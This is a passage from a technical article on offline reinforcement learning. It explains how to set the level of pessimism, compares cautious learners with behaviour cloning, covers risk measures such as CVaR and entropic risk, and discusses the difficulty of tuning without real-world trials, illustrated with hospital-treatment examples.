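In the paper's formula, λ multiplies the value, so a smaller λ means more caution, and at λ = 0 only the imitation term remains. The paper's text, however, describes λ as multiplying the imitation term, so a practitioner who relied on the text would adjust λ in the wrong direction.

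Imitation works well if the recorded decisions were close to the best possible. For a single repeated decision, it can beat every moderate level of caution. When decisions vary between patients or follow one another, a cautious learner can imitate in some situations and not in others, which often works better than imitating in all of them.

### Measuring distance from expert data

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a dataset by its **single-policy concentrability coefficient**, written C*:

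C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states s and actions a.

This is the coverage ratio from the first section, applied to the optimal policy. For each state-action pair, d* is the pair's share of that policy's decisions and μ is its share of the records. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so C* cannot be below 1. It equals 1 only when the data is pure expert data, with exactly the distribution that the optimal policy would produce.

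With two treatments and one kind of patient, the optimal policy always gives the better treatment, so C* is 1 divided by that treatment's share of the records. C* is 1.11 if doctors gave it to 90% of patients, 2 if they gave it to half, 10 if they gave it to 10%, and infinite if they never gave it.

Like other measures of coverage, C* is separate from dataset quality. Doctors who always give the second-best treatment produce high-quality data if that treatment is almost as good as the best, but C* is infinite. A guarantee relative to the second-best treatment is then more useful, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their results also hold for comparisons with other policies that the data covers.

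One neglected group can also determine the coefficient. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* describes a case with many equally common kinds of patient. If there are 100 kinds, the data might contain the best treatment for 99 of them in exactly the right proportion, but the best treatment for the last kind in only one record in a million. That last kind makes up 1% of patients, so C* would be 10,000.

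### A single repeated decision

If all patients are alike, the program only has to choose one of several treatments, which is a multi-armed bandit problem. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that choosing the treatment with the highest lower confidence bound keeps regret below roughly √(C*/N), where N is the number of records. If C* is 2 or more, no method can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

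If C* is below 2, a much simpler method does better. The best treatment then has a probability above one half of appearing in each record, so the program can pick the most common treatment and ignore the outcomes. It goes wrong only if the best treatment happens not to be the most common one in the sample. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for its average regret simplifies to

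(2√(C* − 1) / C*)^N.

At C* = 1.5, the bracketed term is 0.943, so the limit on regret is 0.3 percentage points with 100 records and practically zero with 1,000. At C* = 1.9, the limit is still 25 points with 1,000 records, but it is close to zero with 10,000. When C* is above 2, the method can fail no matter how many records there are.

The lower confidence bound does worse here because it uses the outcomes, which are noisy. Suppose both treatments have true survival rates near 50%, but the better one's is 2 points higher and it has 600 of the 900 records. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 3.5 points, so the worse treatment often looks better. With c = 1.48, the coefficient for two estimates and a 5% chance of failure, the penalties add 2.5 points to the better treatment's lead. The program still picks the worse treatment in about 10% of datasets. With 100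 times as many records and a true lead of 0.2 points, the chance of error is the same, so the worst-case regret shrinks only as 1/√N if c stays fixed.

Raising c would prevent most of these errors, but the same change is harmful when the better treatment is rare:

| Caution coefficient c | Chance of error if the better treatment has 600 of 900 records and leads by 2 points | Lead in recorded survival that the better treatment needs if it has 150 of 900 records |
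|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0 points |
| 1.48 | 10% | 6.7 points |
| 3 | 2% | 13.5 points |
| 6 | 0.03% | 27 points |

C* is 1.5 in the middle column and 6 in the last. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no coefficient is best for both values. To match the most-played rule at C* = 1.5, the coefficient has to grow with a power of N, but at C* = 6 that growth makes regret fall more slowly than 1/√N.

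A practitioner usually can't find out which case applies, because C* depends on which treatment is best. But one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. In the example with 600 records of the better treatment, a program with c = 1.48 loses at most about 0.2 points on average, whatever the treatment's true lead. In the example with 150 records, a program that copies the majority loses the whole lead, which could be 30 points. When the data's quality is unknown, a moderate coefficient is therefore safer, even though imitation has the better guarantee for expert data.

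### Several kinds of patient

When patients differ but each still needs only one decision, the problem is a contextual bandit. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for S kinds of patient with S at least 2, the regret of the lower-confidence-bound rule is at most about

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N.

They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, at any value of C*. The rule achieves this without knowing C*. With 100 kinds of patient, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

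| C* | 10,000 records (points) | 1,000,000 records (points) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 1.01 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 18 times |
| 1.25 | 6.0 | 0.51 | 12 times |
| 2 | 11.0 | 1.01 | 11 times |

For expert data, the error falls in proportion to 1/N. As C* rises, the rate moves smoothly toward the usual 1/√N.

The S/N term comes from kinds of patient that never appear in the records. A kind that makes up a share p of the population is missing from N expert records with probability (1 − p)^N. The expected loss, p(1 − p)^N, is largest when p is about 1/N, where it is about 0.37/N. With many such kinds, the losses add up to an amount proportional to S/N, and imitation suffers them as much as any other method. So the rule succeeds here partly because the standard is easier, since no method can still achieve the extremely fast rate that imitation achieves for a single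 kind of patient.

Copying the majority also becomes unreliable. Suppose 76% of future patients are routine cases and 24% are difficult ones. A hospital has records of 1,000 patients. All 608 routine patients received the best treatment. Of the 392 difficult patients, 192 received the best treatment and 200 received a worse one. C* is 1.25, close to that of expert data. But copying the majority gives every difficult patient the worse treatment, and more records in the same proportions would not help. The lower-confidence-bound rule copies the doctors for routine patients because the alternatives have no records. For difficult patients, the two treatments have almost equal penalties, so the rule chooses between them by their outcomes.

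This failure happens only when the records over-represent the difficult patients. If the records had the same mix as future patients, a C* below 2 would mean that doctors gave the best treatment more than half the time to every kind of patient, and copying their most common choice for each kind would work given enough data.

The proof divides the states in the same way. Where the best action is at least ten times as common as all the others together, the difference in penalties almost always leads the learner to choose it, regardless of the recorded outcomes. The share of patients in the remaining states is roughly proportional to C* − 1, which is why C* − 1 appears under the square root.

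The coefficient in the proof is too large to use in practice. For contextual bandits, the penalty is √(2000 ln(2SA/δ)/n), where A is the number of actions. Apart from the logarithm, that is 63 times the penalty for plain bandits. With 100 kinds of patient, 25 treatments, a million records and δ = 1/N, the penalty for a treatment with 10,000 records is 2.1, more than twice the largest possible reward. At realistic sample sizes, this rule would choose the most common treatment in most states where treatments have clearly different numbers of records.

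The fast rate also depends on how coverage is measured. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* contrasts the S/N rate at C* = 1 with its own result that the best possible rate is √(S/N) under a different measure. C* equals 1 only when the data exactly match the optimal policy, whereas the other measure also allows data that match it less closely.

### Decisions in sequence

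For problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues apply the penalty at each step of value iteration, a form of bootstrapping. With H again standing for the planning horizon, their limit on regret is about √(SC*H⁵/N) for any C*. If C* exceeds 1 by no more than roughly 1/N, they prove a faster limit of SH⁴/N. The best that any method can achieve in the worst case is at least about

SH²/N + √(S(C* − 1)H³/N).

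Ignoring factors of the horizon, these limits match at both ends of the range but not in between. At C* = 1.01, √C* is ten times √(C* − 1), so the proven regret bound could be about ten times higher than necessary. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm is optimal across the whole range. If so, a practitioner could use the same penalty formula for expert and mixed data without losing much in the worst case.

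In a contextual bandit, a treatment with many more records has a much smaller penalty, so the learner chooses it. Sequences are harder because counts alone don't determine the choice. A treatment's score also includes the penalised value of the next state, so a common treatment can score lower if it leads to states with few records. Rashidinejad and colleagues work through a three-step example in which the best action is at least nine times as common as the alternative, and a variant of the algorithm does achieve the C* − 1 dependence there. The proof has to treat states differently depending on whether the actions' true values differ by more or less than about √((C* − 1)/N).

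The conjecture still appears to be open. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) removed the unnecessary dependence on the horizon with a penalty that accounts for the variance of the next state's value. This reduces the number of records required by a factor of H², or 10,000 for a horizon of 100 steps. However, its limit depends on C* or a modified version that puts less weight on frequently visited states, and neither gives the C* − 1 dependence. The limits in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) and those summarised in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also use C*.

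*A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (Mao and Zhang, 2024) proves a 1/N rate for sequential problems, but for a different algorithm, which weighs many possible models of the environment by how well each explains the data. The lower limit above rules out a 1/N rate for general problems with C* well above 1, so this result must depend on additional assumptions. It does not settle the conjecture about penalised value iteration.

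### When offline learning beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches directly. They assume that the total reward of an episode never exceeds 1, as in tasks that end in success or failure. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limits on regret are:

- Cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N
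- Cautious offline learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

The first term for cloning does not shrink with more data, because even a perfect copy of an imperfect expert is imperfect. With 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 steps and C* = 1.001, the limit is 6 points for cloning and 11 for offline learning at 10 million records, but 5 for cloning and 1 for offline learning at a billion. With enough records, a 0.1% difference from expert data is therefore enough to give offline learning the lower limit.

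Kumar and colleagues prove that when C* is exactly 1, every method has a worst-case regret of at least about SH/N, which cloning already achieves. All of cloning's errors then come from states missing from the data, where a cautious learner has no better information. Offline reinforcement learning can therefore beat cloning on expert data only if the problem has some helpful structure or the data differs slightly from what the optimal policy would produce.

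Such a difference can arise even when the expert never makes a mistake. If a deployed robot starts from different positions than it did in the recordings, it reaches different states, and C* rises above 1. Cloning can then do badly in states that the expert rarely visited.

Offline reinforcement learning benefits when there are few **critical states**, in which only a few actions are good. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes, but it has to steer precisely through a narrow doorway. A value-based learner can use rewards to learn that many actions in the room are acceptable and quickly settle on one, while a clone is trained to reproduce the expert's exact mixture. Kumar and colleagues prove that offline learning can at least match cloning if critical states take up at most 1/H of the time, or about one step in an episode of H steps. The proof also requires a minimum number of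 records for every state-action pair, which expert data rarely provides, so the result gives only limited support for offline learning on such data.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that offline learning from noisy expert data can beat cloning from the same amount of clean expert data. Their theory assumes that every state-action pair the optimal policy visits often enough makes up at least a share b of the records. For b proportional to √H/N, they derive a bound on regret that grows with √H, compared with H for cloning. But they also assume that total reward is at most 1, so regret can't exceed 1 and a bound of √H is uninformative. A larger b can give a meaningful bound, but it requires much better coverage of the optimal policy. Their experiments provide stronger evidence for the argument.

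#### The experiments

On small grid worlds, behaviour cloning did best when C* was 1. When only the starting positions changed, cautious offline learning did much better, and its advantage grew as data from random behaviour replaced part of the expert data.

Kumar and colleagues then compared cloning with CQL on simulated robots, using expert data for both. The table shows success rates or scores in percent, averaged over three runs:

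| Task | Cloning | CQL without tuning | CQL with offline tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53 | 21 | 56 |
| Medium maze, varied starting points | 55 | 19 | 67 |
| Large maze | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Large maze, varied starting points | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Robot arm: pick, place, open, grasp | 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Robot arm: close, open, grasp | 17 | 20 | 50 |
| Robot arm: open, grasp | 33 | 23 | 52 |
| Robot hand: hammer | 71 | 63 | 78 |
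| Robot hand: door | 86 | 70 | 79 |
| Robot hand: pen | 73 | 64 | 74 |
| Robot hand: move an object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CQL beat cloning on only one task without tuning and on eight with it, though several of those eight leads are within the variation between runs. The clearest gains are on the robot-arm tasks. The tuning used no new trials, and the comparison favored cloning by using its best score from any point in training.

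These results are weak evidence about the best caution coefficient. Most of the adjustments Kumar and colleagues describe, such as randomly switching off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, change how the neural networks fit the data. An untuned cautious learner can therefore perform worse than a clone for reasons unrelated to its level of caution.

Noisy data made a much bigger difference. On the three robot-arm tasks, CQL scored 86%, 90% and 92% with noisy expert data, compared with 24%, 50% and 52% with the same amount of clean expert data. Since the method was the same, the gain must come mainly from the data. With noisy data, the learner could see what happens after a mistake and how to recover, which is missing from perfect demonstrations. CQL with noisy expert data also clearly beat cloning with clean expert data on seven Atari games.

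Two refinements of cloning also use the rewards. One clones only the episodes with the highest total reward, which can remove bad behaviour but also discards data. The other estimates the value of each action under the behaviour policy and shifts probability once toward the better actions. Kumar and colleagues show that repeating this improvement many times can do much better on long tasks, because the learner can combine good parts of different episodes. On the Atari games with noisy data, CQL beat the single-improvement method even though Kumar and colleagues had tuned that method with trials in the games.

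Evidence from 2026 doesn't show a general advantage for offline learning over cloning. Cloning beat CQL in the pricing simulation from the previous section, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. The book suggests that if a more sophisticated method cannot beat cloning, the data may contain too little information for improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates. In the first case, the clone may already be about as good as the data allows, but in the second, more caution might help.

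### Good scores without correct rewards

A learner can beat a clone without learning from the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline learning methods. On several datasets for the hopping robot, policies trained on these wrong rewards did much better than both the behaviour policy and its clone. Some also beat policies trained on the true rewards.

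In the hopping robot task, each recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contains nothing from after a fall. A cautious learner gives low values to anything outside the data. If all rewards are zero, this penalty is the only difference between policies, so the learner looks for a policy that stays within the recorded states for as long as possible. For this robot, that means staying upright, which is also necessary for a high score.

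Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within the recorded states and actions over the long term. They call data positively biased if every policy that stays within it is nearly optimal, in which case the learner succeeds even with the wrong reward. Pure expert data is an extreme case, because the only way to stay within it is to behave like the expert.

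Staying within the data differs from cloning because it requires looking ahead. A clone repeats common actions even if they lead to a fall several steps later, while a cautious learner avoids them because the recordings end at the fall. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent must reach a key without touching lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A learner with a penalty proportional to 1/√n reached the key under each of three wrong reward functions, while the clone failed. Extreme caution leads to copying the most common action in a one-step problem, but over a sequence of steps it can produce a better policy than the one in the data.

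Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall from the data for the hopping and walking robots. If the learner had known that a fall ends the episode, negated rewards could have made falling early attractive, since it would stop the losses. With those steps removed, a fall leads outside the data, where the penalty applies.

The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. All recordings of the running robot have 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. On these recordings, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or its clone. The effect was also weaker on datasets with many different behaviours, because these offer many ways to stay within the data. So more varied data can make a learner more dependent on correct rewards.

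ATAC and PSPI, two methods with proven pessimism guarantees, were generally robust to wrong rewards on biased data. IQL was less robust, and CQL was the least robust of the four. On 15 robot-arm tasks, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards usually matched or beat cloning. But cloning beat offline learning with the true rewards on many of these tasks, so matching cloning is a weak sign that a method has learned from rewards.

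To find out how much of a score comes from the rewards, Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well. They measure a dataset's positive bias as

best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with any of the three wrong rewards).

If the best possible score is 100 and the wrong rewards give 90, 80 and 75, the bias is 100/(100 - 75), or 4. If the lowest score is 0, the bias is 1. If the lowest score is 100, the bias is infinite, as it was for ATAC on the expert datasets of the hopping and walking robots.

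The same check would help when choosing a caution coefficient. On positively biased data, raising the coefficient can improve the score by keeping the robot upright, even if it makes the learner less responsive to rewards. A setting that works well on such data may not suit data without this bias. Chen and colleagues' settings, described in the previous section, come partly from the same hopping and walking datasets, so the high caution for expert data may partly reflect how those recordings ended.

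Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also work against the user, so a cautious learner may fail even with the correct reward. For example, intensive-care records end when a patient either dies or recovers and leaves. If a program treated both endings as leaving the data, a high enough penalty would make it favour treatments that keep patients in intensive care.

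## How much of the setting is the user's own attitude to risk?

So far, caution has mostly been a means to good average results, and this kind of caution should decrease as relevant records accumulate. But a hospital may also accept a slightly worse average in exchange for fewer disasters. That preference is about the outcomes themselves, so having more records is no reason to change it.

Either motive can lead a practitioner to raise the same setting. A setting chosen to suit the user's own tolerance for risk can still have less effect as the dataset grows. The test level of Sonabend-W and colleagues and the risk level of Wang and Zhou both work this way, because they apply only to uncertainty about the environment.

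### Measuring bad outcomes

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR), a common measure of bad outcomes, is the mean of the worst fraction q of outcomes. At q = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a smaller q means more risk aversion. Many papers write α for q, while others use α for the fraction left out, so the worst tenth can appear as α = 0.1 or α = 0.9.

Suppose treatment A gives 90% of patients a recovery score of 0.70 and the rest 0.60. Treatment B gives 90% of patients 0.85 and the rest 0.10.

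| Outcomes averaged | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Worst half | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Worst fifth | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Worst tenth | 0.60 | 0.10 |

B is better for anyone who averages over more than the worst 43% of outcomes, and A is better for anyone who averages over less. These are the true distributions, so collecting more records would not settle the disagreement.

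The same formula can also express caution about limited data. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to beliefs about the environment. It calculates a policy's average reward in each plausible environment, then averages those values over the worst fraction q of environments. Once there are enough records to establish both treatments' true averages, every plausible environment gives B 0.78 and A 0.69. This version then picks B at any q, while CVaR over outcomes still picks A at q = 0.1.

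### Risk over a whole stay or at each step

A user can measure risk over a sequence of decisions either by applying CVaR once to the total reward (**static** risk) or by applying it at every step to the value of what follows (**dynamic** risk).

Static and dynamic CVaR can give very different results. Suppose a hospital stay has ten steps, and at each step the patient is stable with probability 90%, independently of the other steps. Each stable step earns a reward of 1, so the average total is 9. The static CVaR at q = 0.1 is the average total in the worst tenth of stays, which is about 7.2. The dynamic CVaR at q = 0.1 is 0, because it counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at every step, and the patient is unstable in all of them. Only one patient in ten billion would be unstable at all ten steps. To get 7.2 from the dynamic version, the user would have to set q to about 0.35.

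Static risk is easier to interpret, but the best action may then depend on how much reward the patient has already accumulated, and an action that seems less risky at one time may seem more risky later. Dynamic risk avoids this problem and suits bootstrapping, which calculates values step by step. *One Risk to Rule Them All* adopts it partly because at every step it discourages the policy from leaving the data. The paper acknowledges that a dynamic measure is hard to choose and that the result can be too conservative.

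### One setting for both kinds of uncertainty

The method in that paper, 1R2R, uses a single q for randomness in the world and for lack of data. It works as follows:

1. It trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and reward, each as a bell curve, and keeps the five that predict best on held-out records.
2. It starts from a recorded state and simulates the current policy for one step or five.
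3. At each simulated step, it draws ten candidate next states from the five models and ranks them by estimated value.
4. It continues from a randomly chosen bad candidate. At q = 0.9 it chooses among the worst nine, and at q = 0.5 among the worst five.
5. It trains the policy and the value estimates on equal parts recorded and simulated data.

The ten candidates can differ because the models make different predictions, a sign of epistemic uncertainty, or because each model predicts a variable result, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The tilt toward bad candidates penalises both kinds of uncertainty without distinguishing between them.

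The paper derives a formula for a simple case. Each model predicts a bell curve with standard deviation σ_A, and the centres of these curves vary between models with standard deviation σ_E. If value changes in proportion to the next state, with slope K, then

CVaR = average value − k(q) × |K| × √(σ_E² + σ_A²).

The factor k(q) acts as the caution coefficient. It is 0.20 at q = 0.9, 0.80 at q = 0.5 and 1.75 at q = 0.1.

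As data accumulates, σ_E goes to zero but σ_A does not. The table shows the penalty at q = 0.1 if individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.2, K is 1 and the models disagree by the standard error of the average:

| Records | Penalty for both kinds of uncertainty | Penalty for lack of data alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 0.35 | 0 |

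The combined penalty never falls below 0.35, which is right for a user who dislikes variable outcomes. But a user who chose q = 0.1 only because data was scarce would have to raise q to 1 by hand as records accumulated. Otherwise, the program would keep avoiding treatments whose outcomes are better on average but more variable.

The combined penalty also gives weak protection against sparse data when outcomes are noisy. The penalty for a treatment with four records is only 0.04 higher than for an equally variable treatment with unlimited records. With a separate penalty for lack of data, the difference would be 0.18. A single q can therefore make a program both too cautious about variable outcomes and not cautious enough about rare treatments.

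### What 1R2R achieved

The first tests, presented at a conference in 2023, used standard simulated robots whose movements involve no randomness. The goal was a high average score, so any benefit from risk aversion had to come from handling limited data. Without the tilt toward bad outcomes, training diverged on several datasets, including the random data for the hopping and walking robots. Removing the tilt also lowered the score on the hopping robot's medium-replay data from 93 to 55. Replacing the five models with one made training unstable on some datasets too. But the tilt did not help on the hopping robot's medium-expert data, where the score was 82 with it and 89 without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

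A currency-exchange task tested risk aversion as a preference. The program has to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, while the exchange rate fluctuates. Waiting for a better rate pays off on average but sometimes ends badly. On a scale where 100 is the average result of a policy trained online, the scores were:

| Method | Average | Mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
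| 1R2R | 79 | 64 |
| 1R2R with one model | 80 | 61 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 100 | 31 |
| TD3+BC | 100 | 27 |

Here the method did nearly as well with one model as with five, so disagreement between models mattered little. The risk came from the exchange rate itself, and more data would not remove it. Whether 79 and 64 is better than 100 and 31 depends on what the user wants.

Good average performance and good worst-case performance do not always conflict. In a simulation of HIV treatment, 1R2R averaged 74 overall and 54 in the worst tenth of runs. RAMBO, which is pessimistic about its learned model but neutral about random outcomes, scored 73 and 53. Guarding against model errors was enough to do well on both measures here.

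1R2R did poorly on medium-expert data. When random forces pushed the walking robot hard, 1R2R scored 11 in the worst tenth of runs, compared with 60 for TD3+BC, which ignores risk. On medium-replay data from the same robot, 1R2R scored 46 and TD3+BC scored 30. The paper cites earlier findings that methods based on a learned model do less well on data that mixes distinct behaviours. Lowering q therefore doesn't make up for a weak policy, even for a user who only cares about the worst outcomes.

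The researchers tuned q by trying 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and keeping whichever worked best in the simulator. They kept 0.9, the least cautious value, on nine of the 12 datasets where the goal was a high average, but on only six of the 14 where the goal was good results in the worst tenth of outcomes. This fits the idea that a user's aversion to risk adds to the caution that limited data requires, although the tasks also differed. The search did not include values below 0.5, even for the worst-tenth goal, but applying q at every step makes the policy more cautious than applying it once would.

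### Two settings for two purposes

An earlier method handles the two purposes with separate parts. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced O-RAAC, which chooses

action = imitated action + λ × adjustment.

One network imitates the recorded behaviour, and another learns an adjustment to it. A third estimates the distribution of total rewards, which the method uses to calculate CVaR. λ limits how far the policy can move from the data, so a smaller λ means more caution. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the data whatever q is. A practitioner can therefore increase λ as relevant data accumulates while leaving q at the level the user prefers. The practitioner has to make this change manually because λ, like other forms of behaviour regularisation, does not respond to the number of records.

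A test with a simulated car isolates the effect of the user's attitude to risk, because the learner could collect new data and did not need the imitation part. The car earned more by reaching its goal sooner, but each step above a speed limit carried a 20% chance of a penalty. A risk-neutral learner drove as fast as possible and scored 80 on average but 16 in the worst tenth of runs. The risk-averse learner stayed below the limit and scored 48 on both measures.

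A third learner was also trained to do well in the worst tenth of outcomes, but it assumed that total rewards follow a bell curve, so it underestimated the risk and drove as fast as the risk-neutral learner. The formula for 1R2R has the same limitation when bad outcomes are rare and severe.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested O-RAAC offline on six robot datasets, to which they added random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far. They compared it with a version that had the same kind of imitation part but maximised the average return. O-RAAC did better on the worst tenth of outcomes on all six datasets, as intended, and also had a better average on five. On expert data from the hopping robot, its average was 1,385, compared with 783 for the other version.

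A setting meant to express a preference can therefore improve the average too, partly because robots that avoid falling collect rewards for longer. Maximising CVaR also gives some protection against misleading data, because it is equivalent to maximising the worst-case average when any outcome may be up to 1/q times as likely as estimated. The paper reports that it helped most on data with little variety, such as expert data.

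However, aversion to bad outcomes could not replace the imitation part. Without it, the average on medium data from the hopping robot fell from 1,482 to 113. A network that estimates how variable the outcomes are can still be badly wrong about actions missing from the dataset.

Later tests do not show that either design is generally better. In the currency-exchange task, O-RAAC scored zero on both measures, while CODAC scored highest on the worst-tenth measure, at 68. CODAC also has separate parts, one that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data and one that applies a risk measure to the outcomes.

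*One Risk to Rule Them All* itself suggests composite risk measures as a next step, so that users can adjust the two aversions independently. A simple version would be

score = average value − c_E × σ_E − c_A × σ_A,

where c_E sets caution about limited data and c_A expresses the user's preference. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) builds a more general version in two layers. The inner layer is a loss function that can reflect the randomness of the world, and the outer layer is a risk measure over plausible environments. Once the data identifies the true environment, the outer layer has no effect, but the loss function still applies.

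Two settings help only if the program can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) warn in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ensembles often mix them up.

Epistemic uncertainty can persist in a large dataset because of the attitude to risk of the person whose decisions it records. For example, a risk-averse operator replaces a machine early to avoid a breakdown, so the records contain little about how worn machines perform. A risk-seeking operator delays replacement and leaves different gaps. Another decade of records from the same operator would leave most of these gaps unfilled, so a learner with a different attitude to risk would still need to be cautious.

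### How much data a risk-averse user needs

Theoretical work from 2026 keeps the two purposes apart but finds a link between them. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, study one-step decisions. Their learner picks the policy with the highest value of

estimated risk measure − L × R.

The user chooses the risk measure, which can be the average reward, CVaR or one of several others. R is an upper bound on the error in the estimated reward distribution, and it shrinks as relevant data accumulate. L is the most that the risk measure can change per unit of that error. For rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average and 1/q for CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction q of rewards. A user who cares about the worst tenth therefore needs a penalty ten times as large as one who cares about the average, given the same data. The user's preference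 doesn't change as data accumulate, but it determines how much caution a given shortage of data requires.

Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk measures involve "no additional statistical cost". This is true of the rate, since the upper bound on regret still shrinks as 1/√n. But the bound is also proportional to L, which is ten times larger for the worst tenth of outcomes than for the average, so the same guarantee takes 100 times as many records. The number actually needed may be closer to ten times as many, because a tenth of the recorded outcomes fall in the worst tenth.

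Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend this to decisions in sequence. For static risk, their limit on the shortfall from the best policy is roughly

H² × L × √(C*S/K),

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, K the number of recorded episodes and C* the coverage ratio from the previous section. L is again 1/q for CVaR. They also prove lower limits, which show that no method can improve on the 1/√K rate in the worst case.

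They state a similar limit for dynamic risk, but a simple example contradicts it. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of deteriorating at each of 19 steps, and anyone who avoids deterioration even once recovers fully (reward 1). Patients who deteriorate all 19 times receive one of two treatments, one that saves them (reward 1) and one that does not (reward 0). With q = 0.1, the dynamic score depends entirely on which treatment these patients would get, but only one patient in 10¹⁹ gets that far. With a trillion recorded patients and both treatments equally common, the stated limit on the shortfall is about 0.01, before constants and logarithms. But the records would almost certainly contain no such patient, so the program could only guess, and a wrong guess would produce a shortfall of 1. The data needed for dynamic CVaR can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

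Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, prove exponential growth for another dynamic measure. **Entropic risk** scores a random reward X as

−(1/β) × ln E[e^(−βX)].

A larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes, and as β approaches 0 the score approaches the average. For the two treatments at the start of this section, raising β from 1 to 5 lowers B's score from 0.74 to 0.52, while A's stays at 0.69.

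In their algorithm, β stays fixed, and a separate penalty for lack of data shrinks as the records of each state-action pair accumulate. A higher β makes this penalty larger, as a higher L does for Wan and colleagues. They prove that in the worst case, for a small enough permitted shortfall, any method needs a number of records at least proportional to

(e^(βH) + e^(−βH) − 2) / β²,

where H is now the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Compared with a risk-neutral user who wants the same accuracy, this lower limit increases as follows:

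| β × horizon | β for a horizon of 100 steps | Increase in the records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.05 | 6 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 220 times |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.2 million times |

A mild risk preference barely affects the guarantee, but a strong one can make it unattainable, because the risk measure weights outcomes exponentially. When β × horizon is 10, the worst possible total counts about 22,000 times as much as the best, so an outcome too rare to appear in most datasets can determine the score. The formula gives the same result for a negative β, which describes a risk-seeking user, because rare successes are as hard to estimate as rare disasters.

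The number of records that Bahrami and colleagues prove sufficient grows at the same exponential rate but is larger by a factor of about H/d, where H is the horizon and d is the share of time the best policy spends in its least-visited state. They do not know whether this factor is necessary. If the horizon is 100 steps and the best policy spends a thousandth of its time in its least-visited state, the factor is about 100,000, even for a user with a very mild risk preference.

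## Can the setting be chosen without trials in the real environment?

Researchers chose most of the coefficients described so far by running the trained policies in a simulator. A hospital cannot test policies on patients this way, which is why Buckman and colleagues objected to tuning α. The alternative is **off-policy evaluation**, which uses data produced by another policy to estimate how a new policy would perform.

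For some simulated robots, recent methods can choose a good setting without trials in the real environment, mostly when the dataset covers poor, medium and expert behaviour. They still have trouble with datasets that cover a narrow range of behaviour.

### Why the problem is circular

To choose a caution coefficient, a practitioner has to compare the policies that different coefficients produce. The least cautious policies usually depart furthest from the dataset, so their values are the hardest to estimate. The comparison therefore relies on the same unreliable estimates that caution is meant to guard against.

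Comparing values of α is useless if the same estimates are used for both training and tuning. For each α, the program picks the policy with the highest estimated value minus α times a penalty. At α = 0 there is no penalty, so it picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Ranking the resulting policies by estimated value therefore always puts α = 0 first.

In the earlier example with treatments A and B, any c below 1/3 leads to B, and B's four records seem to confirm that choice because their average is higher (0.85, compared with 0.70 for A). Ranking values of c by their penalised scores has the same flaw, because raising c can only lower the best score, which falls from 0.85 at c = 0 to 0.65 at c = 1.

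Fresh records help only partly, because the optimizer's curse applies to choosing settings just as it does to choosing treatments. Suppose B's true average is 0.60, individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the department has held back the records of four more patients who received B. Their average has a standard error of 0.15, so it exceeds 0.70 about 25% of the time, and the practitioner then adopts the wrong setting. If ten settings each favoured a different rare treatment like B, at least one of those treatments would exceed 0.70 by luck about 95% of the time.

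### Why ordinary validation does not carry over

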